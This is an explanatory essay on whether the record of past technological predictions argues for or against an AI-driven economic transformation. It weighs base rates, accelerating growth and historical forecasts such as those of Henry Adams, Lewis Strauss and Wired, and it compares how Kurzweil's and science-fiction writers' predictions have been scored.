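# Does the record of past technological predictions count for or against an AI transformation?

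## What is the argument from precedent?

An argument from precedent judges a prediction by what happened in earlier cases of the same kind. Here the prediction is that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring a transformation, meaning a change as large as the coming of farming or industry, which economists usually measure by a lasting rise in the growth rate. Both critics and defenders of this prediction argue from precedent. Critics point out that people have often expected a new technology to remake the world and have mostly been wrong. Defenders answer that technology did remake the world, and recently, since far more changed in the last few centuries than in the thousand years from 500 to 1500.

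### Base rates and the outside view

The terms used in this dispute come from research on forecasting. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates them with a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, everyone on the team wrote down how long the rest of the work would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, about other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox recalled quite a few, of which about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later.

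The guess of two years was an *inside view*, a forecast from the particulars of the case, such as the chapters already drafted and the pace so far. Fox's answer gave an *outside view*, a forecast from the record of similar cases. Those cases are the *reference class*, and the frequency of an outcome among them is the *base rate*, here a 40% rate of failure. A forecaster who knew only that this was a curriculum project could take 40% as the *prior*, the probability of a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. The forecaster would then adjust that probability for specific evidence. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so its chance of failing was somewhat above 40%.

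Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He also says the method requires the forecaster to choose the reference class properly. That was fairly easy for the textbook, because Fox's teams had done the same job and he knew how their projects had turned out. Much of the disagreement over precedent starts because AI has no such obvious reference class.

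### Two arguments from two records

The argument from failed predictions runs as follows.

1. People have often claimed that a new technology, or their own era, would be without precedent.
2. Most of these claims turned out to be false.
3. The claim that AI will bring a transformation belongs to the same class.
4. So it is probably false too.

*Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction* (Cappelli, 2026) gives a typical example. Exhibits at the 1964 World's Fair in New York showed robots taking over the housework. The exhibits then moved to Disney World, where they presented these robots as imminent for another thirty years.

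Premise 3 is the one that needs defending. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, defends it by denying that AI is "a technology like none before". The great technical advances of the last two hundred years did not bring widespread job losses or social breakdown, but that history is reassuring about AI only if AI resembles those advances. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, turns the premise into a general rule that we should assume we do not live in an especially important time.

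The argument from accelerating change starts from a different record.

1. Over the whole of recorded history, the pace of change has risen enormously.
2. The steady growth that people now think of as normal covers only the last couple of centuries.
3. A forecast that the future will resemble the recent past treats those two centuries as the rule.
4. So, against the whole record, an expectation of continuity is itself a departure from precedent.

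Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest statement of the argument in *This Can't Go On*. He charts the same data on the size of the world economy from two starting dates. The line looks straight when the chart begins in 1950, but keeps getting steeper when it begins in 5000 BC. He also calculates that today's growth cannot last. At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be some 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. He concludes that growth must stagnate, explode and then hit its limits, or collapse.

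However, the calculation has little bearing on this century. A trend that could run for another eighty centuries could easily run for one more, and if it ended in stagnation or collapse, that would not be an AI transformation. What support there is for a further acceleration comes from the shape of the historical curve. Karnofsky acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether the data show one long acceleration or just a few separate eras, each faster than the last.

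The two arguments can both be right about history, because one is based on the claims people made and the other on the changes that took place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some long period a thousand people predicted a transformation and two of them were right. The claims have a failure rate of 99.8%, but the record of changes still contains two transformations, each of which left the world growing faster than before. Another thousand false predictions would halve the success rate of claims without making transformations any rarer. A transformation that nobody predicted would add to the record of changes without affecting the record of claims.

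The failure rate of past claims indicates how much an announcement is worth as evidence, which for transformations seems to be very little. The frequency of past transformations bears on a different question, how probable one is before anyone announces it. Even if announcements of transformations are nearly always wrong, it doesn't follow that transformations nearly never happen. Nor is the Industrial Revolution a reason to trust this year's forecasters.

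People can still disagree about which reference class to use. If one person groups a new invention with television and another groups it with agriculture, both can claim to be taking the outside view, and LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* offers no way to settle the disagreement except "I'm taking my reference class and going home!" They may be stuck partly because they have different predictions in mind.

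### Three claims of different size

The most modest of these predictions is that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy will come to use, as it did steam and electricity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, makes a case of this kind and expects the full economic effect to take time. This prediction doesn't require a break with precedent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a list of five technological transformations since 1770, from the large-scale use of coal to the joining of computers with telecommunications, with a new one beginning about every fifty years.

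A much larger claim is that AI will raise the growth rate as industrialization did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put only the agricultural and industrial revolutions in this category. Electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, but they judge that it did not alter the nature of civilization as farming did, or measures of human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) similarly distinguishes general-purpose technologies, whose effects typically unfold very gradually, from "revolutionary" ones.

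The difference is partly between raising the level of output and raising its growth rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), writing on generative AI and productivity, use the example of the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed higher but growth went back to its old pace. As an invented example, if an economy grows at 2% a year and a technology adds 10% to output over ten years, growth runs at about 3% for the decade and then returns to 2%. Baily and colleagues say that general-purpose technologies raise growth for longer because they set off further inventions. But a longer boost does not imply that growth will settle at several times its old rate, as a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would require.

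The third claim adds a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AI experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank as a technology of the century, like electricity. They gave a 24% chance that it would rank as a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be as significant as the rise of humans. Even specialists therefore considered the electricity-sized outcome the most likely, though they gave the two larger outcomes about the same probability combined.

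The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined, roughly, as AI that outdoes a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert put an 80% chance on AGI arriving before 2100, but the experts were unsure by decades when it would come. If AGI does arrive, their median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039 and the same chance that it comes after 2065.

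The argument from failed predictions weakens some of these claims more than others. It barely weakens the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, since such technologies appear regularly. It most weakens claims about dates. The household robots promised at the 1964 exhibits did not arrive on schedule, which shows that the predicted timing was wrong but not that household robots are impossible. A missed date does not refute the claim about growth either, although a long run of missed dates should lower confidence in the reasoning behind the predictions.

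### Who carries the burden of argument?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's government department, argue that the disagreement over AI's future is much more about history and the nature of technological change than about AI itself. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think AGI is on the horizon and will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do this.

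Transformationalists and skeptics each have a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists consider an AI transformation inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off in an S-curve, but argues that each new curve is steeper than the last, so overall progress never slows. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think a transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Weak skeptics also forecast from long-run curves, but disagree with transformationalists about which curve to use. Their leading figure, Theodore Modis, argues that the trends Kurzweil considers exponential are S-curves. Strong skeptics distrust long-range forecasting of any kind. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

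Past predictions have erred by expecting both too much change and too little. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The acceleration he noticed was real, but his date was wrong, which is a reason for caution about using accelerating change to set a timetable. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%.

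According to Fisher and Severini, any position on AI's future has to answer three questions, none of which admits of scientific proof:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognize it?
- Over what span of time is it reasonable to make technological predictions?
- Will technological development speed up, hold steady or stagnate?

They model the last question as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. If bottlenecks multiply faster than new ideas can clear them, the result is stagnation. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if innovations pull ahead, each making the next one easier, the result is a "singularity" of runaway progress. As evidence of bottlenecks, they cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. That figure alone is not enough to tell which of the three outcomes to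 expect, because if research effort doubles in the same 13 years, the flow of new ideas stays constant.

Fisher and Severini conclude from the three questions that transformationalists face a "high argumentative burden". Transformationalists must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and identifiable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. The strong wing must be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini think requires something closer to faith than to science. They add that the weaker form of the position is difficult but not impossible to defend, and that they do not aim to delegitimize it.

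This argument is persuasive against the claim of inevitability. It is much less persuasive as a general way to divide the burden of proof between the camps, because a transformationalist doesn't need all of the conditions to hold. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term "transformative AI" because a system might change society enormously without human-level abilities. A machine that does a chemist's work adds to output whether or not philosophers agree that it is intelligent. Exponential progress is also the wrong test, because a transformation requires the growth rate to rise, while an economy that grows by 2% every year, as a believer in continuity expects, is already growing exponentially.

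The condition about history applies at least as strongly to skeptics. Kurzweil needs the historical process to stay the same because he extrapolates from it, but so does anyone who expects the steady growth of the last two centuries to continue. Someone who argues from what AI systems can do depends on it less. A strong skeptic can avoid the condition by making no long-range forecast, but then has no grounds for calling a transformation improbable. If nobody can prove an answer to any of the three questions, the lack of proof counts equally against both sides. Fisher and Severini can place the heavier burden on one side only if they also assume that continuity is the default, and people who argue from accelerating change reject that assumption.

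In *Forecasting transformative AI* (August 2021), Karnofsky proposed treating the burden of proof as a prior. When a founder says a startup will be the next Google, listeners think of the many startups that weren't and want to know what makes this one different. A heavy burden of proof is then a low starting probability, and how low depends on the reference class. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a report from his own organization that estimated the chance of AGI almost entirely from how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Its best guess was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky himself put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two thirds. Moving from 20% to two thirds requires evidence, but far less than starting from one in ten thousand would.

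Karnofsky also objects that some forms of the skeptical argument are too general. Presumably some people, at some time, live in the most important century, and a rule that would reliably lead them to deny it is dangerous. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point with a parable about a futurist who answers every prediction of change by saying that things will go on as before. He outscores all his rivals, but a rock carved with the words "nothing ever changes or is interesting" could do his job. People who bet against the rock should expect to lose most of the time. But its inscription would have been the same in 1250 and in 1750, so it could not have helped anyone tell the eve of the Industrial Revolution from an ordinary year.

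Forecasts of an earlier transformation still need stronger evidence. Karnofsky grants that two centuries of growth at a few percent a year make him especially skeptical of forecasts of a transformation in 2036 or earlier.

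## How often have people been wrong that their era was unprecedented?

Critics who argue from failed predictions usually present a short list of famous mistakes. Several of those mistakes look less clear-cut in the original sources. The list also omits predictions that came true and changes that happened after experts said they never would.

### Henry Adams and the law of acceleration

Henry Adams announced a break in history at least twice. The dynamos at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair led him to expect "infinite costless energy within a generation", according to *Is energy the god of progress?*, from Engelsberg Ideas. Seven years later he saw the dynamo at the Paris Exposition and claimed it had broken his historical neck, though Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, asks whether his thinking really changed so abruptly.

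In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Adams tried to measure the change using coal. He calculated that the power the world obtained from coal had doubled about every ten years from 1840 to 1900, a 64-fold increase. He estimated that engines in 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton as engines in 1840, so the tonnage need only have risen about 16 to 21 times. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of ocean steamers in 1905 and halved it for each earlier decade. This gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

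Despite the essay's title, these figures do not show the growth rate rising, because something that doubles every ten years grows at a steady rate of about 7% a year. To show a rise, Adams needed longer doubling times for earlier centuries, but he had no data for them. He suggested a doubling time of fifty or twenty-five years for the eighteenth century, carried the same rate back to 1400 to save trouble, and wrote that the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted".

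He also predicted that, at the rate of progress since 1800, an American living in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". His law required ten more doublings, which would have multiplied the world's power by about a thousand. World energy use rose roughly tenfold over the twentieth century, far short of that even allowing for more efficient machines.

Adams then tried to calculate when the acceleration would end. His essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, dated January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divides the history of thought into phases, by analogy with ice, water and steam. He assumed that each phase lasts the square root of the length of the one before.

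1. The mechanical phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, ran from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years. The religious phase before it would then have lasted 300<sup>2</sup>, or 90,000 years.
2. The electric phase would last √300 years, about seventeen and a half, and end in 1917.
3. The "ethereal" phase, an age of pure mathematics, would last √17.5 years, about four, and bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.
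4. If the mechanical phase ran to 2000 instead, the same steps would give 20 years and then about four and a half, so the limit would come in about 2025.

These dates depend on Adams counting in years. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years. If he had counted in months, thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay, and if he had counted in decades, around 1978. A genuine law would give the same date in any unit. Adams seems to have known that the formula was loose, since he left it to physicists to find a better one.

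Adams also left open what would happen at the limit. Thought might settle into an "indefinitely long stationary period", as the economist John Stuart Mill had foreseen. But if people mastered the forces of the atom, the consequences could be as surprising as "the change of water to vapor". The "straight line to infinity" that Fisher and Severini quote comes from a companion calculation about the speed of thought, in which Adams gave the phases arbitrary numbers. A forecast of either stagnation or explosion is hard to refute, so his clearest mistake is his earlier prediction of unlimited power by 2000.

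### Automation, atomic power and the new economy

In March 1964, a group of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on automation, weapons and civil rights (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). They wrote that the computer and the self-regulating machine had together begun an era as different from the industrial era as the industrial era had been from the agricultural. They said the new system had "almost unlimited productive capacity" and needed less and less human labor. As evidence, they cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, which they expected to speed up, and an unemployment rate that had stayed at 5.5% or above throughout the decade. They thought it would get harder every year to create enough demand to employ everyone, and they proposed a guaranteed income for all.

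Unemployment had fallen to about 5.0% by that August and to 3.8% by February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). That month the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which Congress had created to study the question, delivered its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). The New York Review of Books described the commission's task as being "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", so the commission was perhaps not wholly neutral. The report argued that unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the combined growth of the labor force and output per hour, after an allowance for shorter working hours. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by 2.4% a year, which was too slow. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell even though automation continued.

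The commission found that progress had sped up. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War. But much of the difference came from farming. In the rest of the private economy the rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a revolution led by computers. The commission concluded that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred" and that one was unlikely in the next decade.

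The Ad Hoc Committee's memorandum described the economy of 1964 in terms that proved wrong within two years. It listed rising productivity growth and a permanent jobless class among the things that were "already clear," and it blamed unemployment on machines outpacing people's skills. The committee never said when most jobs would be gone, so a sympathizer could call that prediction early rather than wrong.

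In a 1954 speech to science writers, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter" at home, know of famines only as history and live far longer lives. Some defenders of the nuclear industry say he meant power from fusion, which his agency was then researching in secret. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock reports finding no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he replied that it might be "close at hand".

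Many people in the electricity business did not believe Strauss. The trade magazine Electrical World called the idea a "delusion". The head of a Cleveland utility pointed out that fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, so even free fuel would not have made electricity free. Strauss had also told his audience that he was speaking for himself, not the government. His prediction, the most famous failed promise of the atomic age, was therefore one man's guess and is poor evidence of what people generally expected.

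A fairer test is the Atomic Energy Commission's official 1972 forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 (Gielecki and Hewlett, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*). In May 1994 the country had 99 gigawatts, about an eighth of the low end of the forecast, and no utility had completed a reactor ordered after 1973. Nuclear power still became an important source of electricity, though not a cheap or dominant one. It supplied 21% of US electricity in 1993, and worldwide it generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025 (World Nuclear Association, *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running*, 2026), about 9% of the world's electricity (IntelliNews, 2026).

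In July 1997, during the "new economy" years, Wired published "The Long Boom", an essay by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden. It announced a boom "on a scale never experienced before", in which the world economy could eventually double every dozen years (quoted in Wibbels, *Wired Magazine 1997*). That requires growth of about 6% a year, and the book that followed gave a range of 4% to 6%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Twenty-five years at 4% would have made the world economy 2.7 times as large, and at 6% more than four times, but it only roughly doubled. *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022) called the essay's central idea "a smug neoliberal fantasy". Schwartz and Leyden had been more careful than that implies, because they listed ten "scenario spoilers" that could end the boom (Snopes, *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?*).

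Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also described an economy "in many respects without precedent in our annals" in *Technological innovation and the economy* (Greenspan, 2000). Three months earlier, in a speech on the Federal Reserve website, he had said that people looking back from 2010 might see a "once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation", just another speculative bubble, or elements of both. In January 2001 the Federal Reserve made the first of eleven interest-rate cuts as the economy weakened, and Fox News later quoted Greenspan on "the late 1990s bubble". The innovations were real, but they did not bring the lasting boom that Wired had described.

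### Wrong denials and correct predictions

Experts have been just as wrong in the other direction. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, since firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. He did not foresee the chain reaction, in which each split atom sets off others. He had been more hopeful in 1904, when he knew less. Gielecki and Hewlett note that he predicted then that control over radioactive decay would yield enormous energy from tiny amounts of matter.

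Powered flight has a similar history. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. In October 1903, after a much-publicized flying machine crashed, the New York Times suggested that a working one might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years.

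People have made the same mistake about whole eras. The Marquis de Condorcet forecast unlimited human progress, including longer lives and more food from less land, in a book published in 1795, the year after his death. Thomas Malthus answered in 1798 that population growth would always pull living standards back down. That described the past fairly well, but industrial countries were about to break the pattern. Adams recalled a later version of the same belief in *A Law of Acceleration*. He wrote that fifty years earlier, scientists had taken for granted that the acceleration could not last, and that a generation of men had died expecting growth to level off.

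Other people made radical predictions that came true. In 1820 Thomas Gray proposed a national network of steam railways, when Britain's few steam locomotives mostly hauled coal. By 1850 the country had about 6,000 miles of track. In 1913 H. G. Wells predicted that scientists would discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, and Bodansky (2004), in *Nuclear Power Development*, credits him with the right year. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, traced his interest in atomic energy to reading Wells in 1932, so the forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling.

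The enthusiasts for electricity in 1900 were also largely right about its importance. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating* reports that US utilities generated 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 69 billion in 1926. Output therefore doubled in less than five years on average, twice the pace that had astonished Adams.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

The table sorts some of these cases by whether people predicted a radical change and whether it came.

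| | The change came | The change did not come |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted it | Condorcet on progress (1795); Gray on railways (1820); enthusiasts for electricity (about 1900); Wells on atomic energy (1913) | Adams on unlimited power by 2000 (1904); Strauss on electricity too cheap to meter (1954); the Triple Revolution memorandum (1964); Wired's Long Boom (1997) |
| People denied it or did not expect it | Malthus on living standards (1798); Kelvin on flight (1896); Rutherford on atomic energy (1933) | Most inventions in most years, which few people remember |

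The top row has four successes and four failures, but the 50% success rate is worthless because an afternoon's reading could double either number. The cases are ones people remember because they were embarrassing, quotable or strikingly right. People still quote "too cheap to meter", but few remember that utilities objected to it. Correct predictions may be especially easy to forget, because a forecast of railways no longer seems bold once railways are ordinary.

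The bottom right cell must be by far the largest, since most new products have little effect and nobody expects them to, but almost no one writes those cases down. Without them, we can't tell whether radical change is more common after someone predicts it than when nobody does. The table also counts statements rather than technologies, so atomic energy appears both as a success for Wells and as a mistake by Rutherford.

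The success rate also depends on what "unprecedented" means. If it means that an economy produced more than ever before, the claim is true in nearly every year of steady growth. If it means a lasting rise in the growth rate, the claims about railways, electricity and atomic energy are doubtful successes at best, and only Condorcet's is a clear one. Few people who made such claims said which they meant. The automation commission declined to judge whether the computer, nuclear power and molecular biology were more "revolutionary" than the telephone, electric power and bacteriology, saying that this was beyond its knowledge.

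Some predictions contain several claims that have to be judged separately. In the 1470s Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe, warned that printing would corrupt young readers and ruin scribes like himself. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* treats his polemic as an early example of a familiar kind of alarm. Nobody can determine whether printing corrupted young readers, but he was right about scribes. According to Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, the press effectively ended a 4,500-year-old profession.

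Timing makes scoring harder still. According to Weber, the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson in 1745 imagined a factory with a single employee, and companies have since built "lights-out" factories that run almost without people. A scorer in 1845 or 1945 would have marked Vaucanson wrong. But if any later success counts, a prediction without a deadline can never fail. Scoring substance and date separately would be better. Vaucanson would then pass on substance, and Wired, which named a period of 25 years, would fail on both.

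A fair count would have to sample a body of writing rather than rely on famous quotations. A researcher might draw articles at random from the same newspapers and journals at fixed intervals and record every statement about the effects of a new technology, including denials and predictions of small change. The researcher would need to decide how large a change would confirm a prediction, and by what date, before looking up what happened. Fifty articles repeating the idea of a new economy should count as roughly one prediction, because their writers were reading one another. The researcher would also need a rule on whether to include prophecies of the end of the world, since they would lower the success rate a great deal.

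Such a count would show how often radical change followed a prediction of it and how often it came without one. Comparing the two frequencies is the only way to tell whether change is more likely when it has been predicted.

The automation commission used two systematic studies, but they examined innovations rather than claims that an era was unprecedented. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations and found that the average time from discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for them to spread faster than before. The commission warned that so few cases could not be conclusive. Researchers have also scored sets of technology forecasts that gave dates, which are easier to judge than claims about an era.

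### Does it matter that every era feels this way?

ITIF argues that people have long believed the pace of change became unprecedented in their own time, so the belief must come from something other than the pace of change. This argument seems not to require a count of how often people were wrong. Besides Adams, ITIF's examples include the futurist Alvin Toffler, who in 1970 called the changes around him "bigger, deeper, and more important than the industrial revolution". ITIF offers two explanations for the belief. One is that announcing a revolution attracts more attention than reporting nothing new. The other is that people overestimate change in a few things close to them, such as phones, and ignore the many things that barely change.

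If people in every era feel that their own is unprecedented, whatever is happening around them, then the feeling is as likely in slow periods as in fast ones. It is therefore not evidence that change is accelerating, and finding that people have always felt this way is not evidence against acceleration either.

It is also doubtful that people have always felt their era was unprecedented. ITIF's examples all date from 1900 or later, when industrial economies were already growing fast by earlier standards. Adams did write that in every age man has "bitterly and justly complained that Nature hurried and hustled ...", but he gave no evidence from slower centuries. If people writing in, say, 1100 seldom thought that new techniques were remaking their world, then the feeling does respond to the pace of change, at least roughly.

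Successive generations can also all be right that change is faster than ever. An economy of 100 units that grows by 2% a year adds 2 units in a year. After 35 years it has doubled, and the same 2% adds 4 units. Each generation sees larger additions than any before it, even though the growth rate is constant. If the growth rate is rising too, change is faster in both absolute and percentage terms. The automation commission explained the mood of the 1960s in a similar way. It considered a doubling of output per hour in 24 years "quite enough to justify the feeling of continuous change".

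Memory probably distorts the comparison. Weber borrows the term "shifting baselines" from conservation, where a young fisherwoman takes today's thin catch as normal because she never saw larger ones. Similarly, few people now notice the absence of laundresses, telephone operators and bus conductors. Someone who has forgotten how much machines changed earlier lives will tend to exaggerate how special the present is. But people also get used to recent changes quickly, which would lead them to underestimate how unusual the present is. Weber's examples do not show which effect is stronger.

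ITIF has some direct evidence that change has not sped up, which matters more than the argument from feeling. Radio went from 10% of US households in 1925 to 68% a decade later, which rivals the spread of recent devices. US and European productivity growth was very low in the years before ITIF wrote. ITIF also counts the growth of US patents, 3.8% a year from 2006 to 2015, as a sign that change did not accelerate, though at that rate the annual number doubles in about 19 years. All these figures end by 2017, before the current generation of AI systems.

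The same evidence undermines ITIF's use of Adams. To show that the present is not exceptional, ITIF describes how subways, electric light, cars and airplanes transformed American cities between the late 1890s and the early 1920s. Registered motor vehicles rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926. Adams was writing during those years that new forces had broken the continuity of history. On ITIF's account, he had good reason to think his period was unusual, even though he was wrong about where the trend would lead.

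## How accurate have technology forecasts been?

Several people have scored sets of technology forecasts, and their results range from 3% to 100% correct. Much of that range comes from which predictions the scorers chose and what they counted as a success, though forecasters also differ in skill.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right about it. For the same reason, Arb used only their nonfiction, such as essays and interviews.

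Arb collected about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and extracted every technology-related prediction it could find. Raters marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous. Karnofsky's totals cover predictions about developments at least 30 years ahead. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

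| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

If the ambiguous cases count as failures, the shares fall to 35%, 40% and 28%.

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that there would be no time travel.

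Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He finds Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, but admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. A score of 44% would be remarkable for predictions that each had a one-in-twenty chance of coming true, but poor for predictions that most informed people already believed. Arb's raters tried to allow for this by grading how far each prediction went beyond the conventional wisdom of its time. Difficult predictions should come true less often, but Asimov and Clarke scored slightly higher on them (48% and 58%) than on the rest. The raters may have graded some predictions as difficult partly because they came true.

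The individual grades are also open to dispute. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb first marked this right, citing autopilots and an Air Force command post. Arb's data collector changed the grade to ambiguous after a reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions they both identified, even after Spicer had adjusted the instructions because the model was generally harsher.

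### Why Kurzweil scores either 86% or 7%

Ray Kurzweil's supporters often credit him with 86% accuracy. The figure comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), his own review of 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in the 1990s in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups. He still cited the figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), where his example of a miss was self-driving cars by 2009.

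The programmer Dan Luu arrived at 7%, or 4 correct out of 59. Luu scored a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in support of the 86%. The two sets of predictions only partly overlap, because Kurzweil's 147 were all for 2009, while the Wikipedia list also has a long section for 2019.

The difference in samples cannot explain the whole gap, because the two scorers also disagree about very similar predictions. Kurzweil counts his forecast of displays that project images onto the eye as correct because such displays existed. Luu marked a forecast of displays in eyeglasses wrong, reasoning that pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999 and that limited use ten years later was no achievement. On telephones that translate speech, Kurzweil points to phone apps released in 2009, while Luu calls the technology "basically hopeless"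 in 2010.

Kurzweil is lenient about dates as well. He had made his predictions by decade, so he treats those he expects to come true within a few years as "essentially correct". Luu requires every part of a prediction to come true on time. A forecast that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books fails Luu's test because only the book-sized ones had arrived.

Both rules have faults. If a single prototype is enough, almost any forecast counts as correct, while rejecting a list of four because one item is wrong penalizes forecasters for being specific. On the first issue, Luu's reading is more useful for judging claims about how much the world will change, because how widely people use a device matters more to those claims than whether one exists.

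A forecaster's score also depends on how the scorer divides the forecasts into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil divided the same book's forecasts into 108 predictions and called 89 of them entirely correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong, who organized an independent scoring, divided them into 172. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A scorer who counts this as two predictions marks one wrong and one right, for a score of 50%, while a scorer who counts it as one prediction gives it zero.

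Armstrong's volunteers rated each of the 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through another website, was harsher, with 30% and 57% in those categories. These figures are better estimates than either 86% or 7%, since the raters were not grading their own work and the scale allowed for partial success. The raters might still have been biased. One reader suggested that raters who don't know about the newest products will wrongly mark predictions false.

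Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did much worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned ratings. According to Slashdot, 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false", with the rest undecided. Luu objects that the volunteers could skip statements, so adding up all the ratings is meaningless. Averaging the ratings for each statement first leaves only 3 of the 105 closest to "true".

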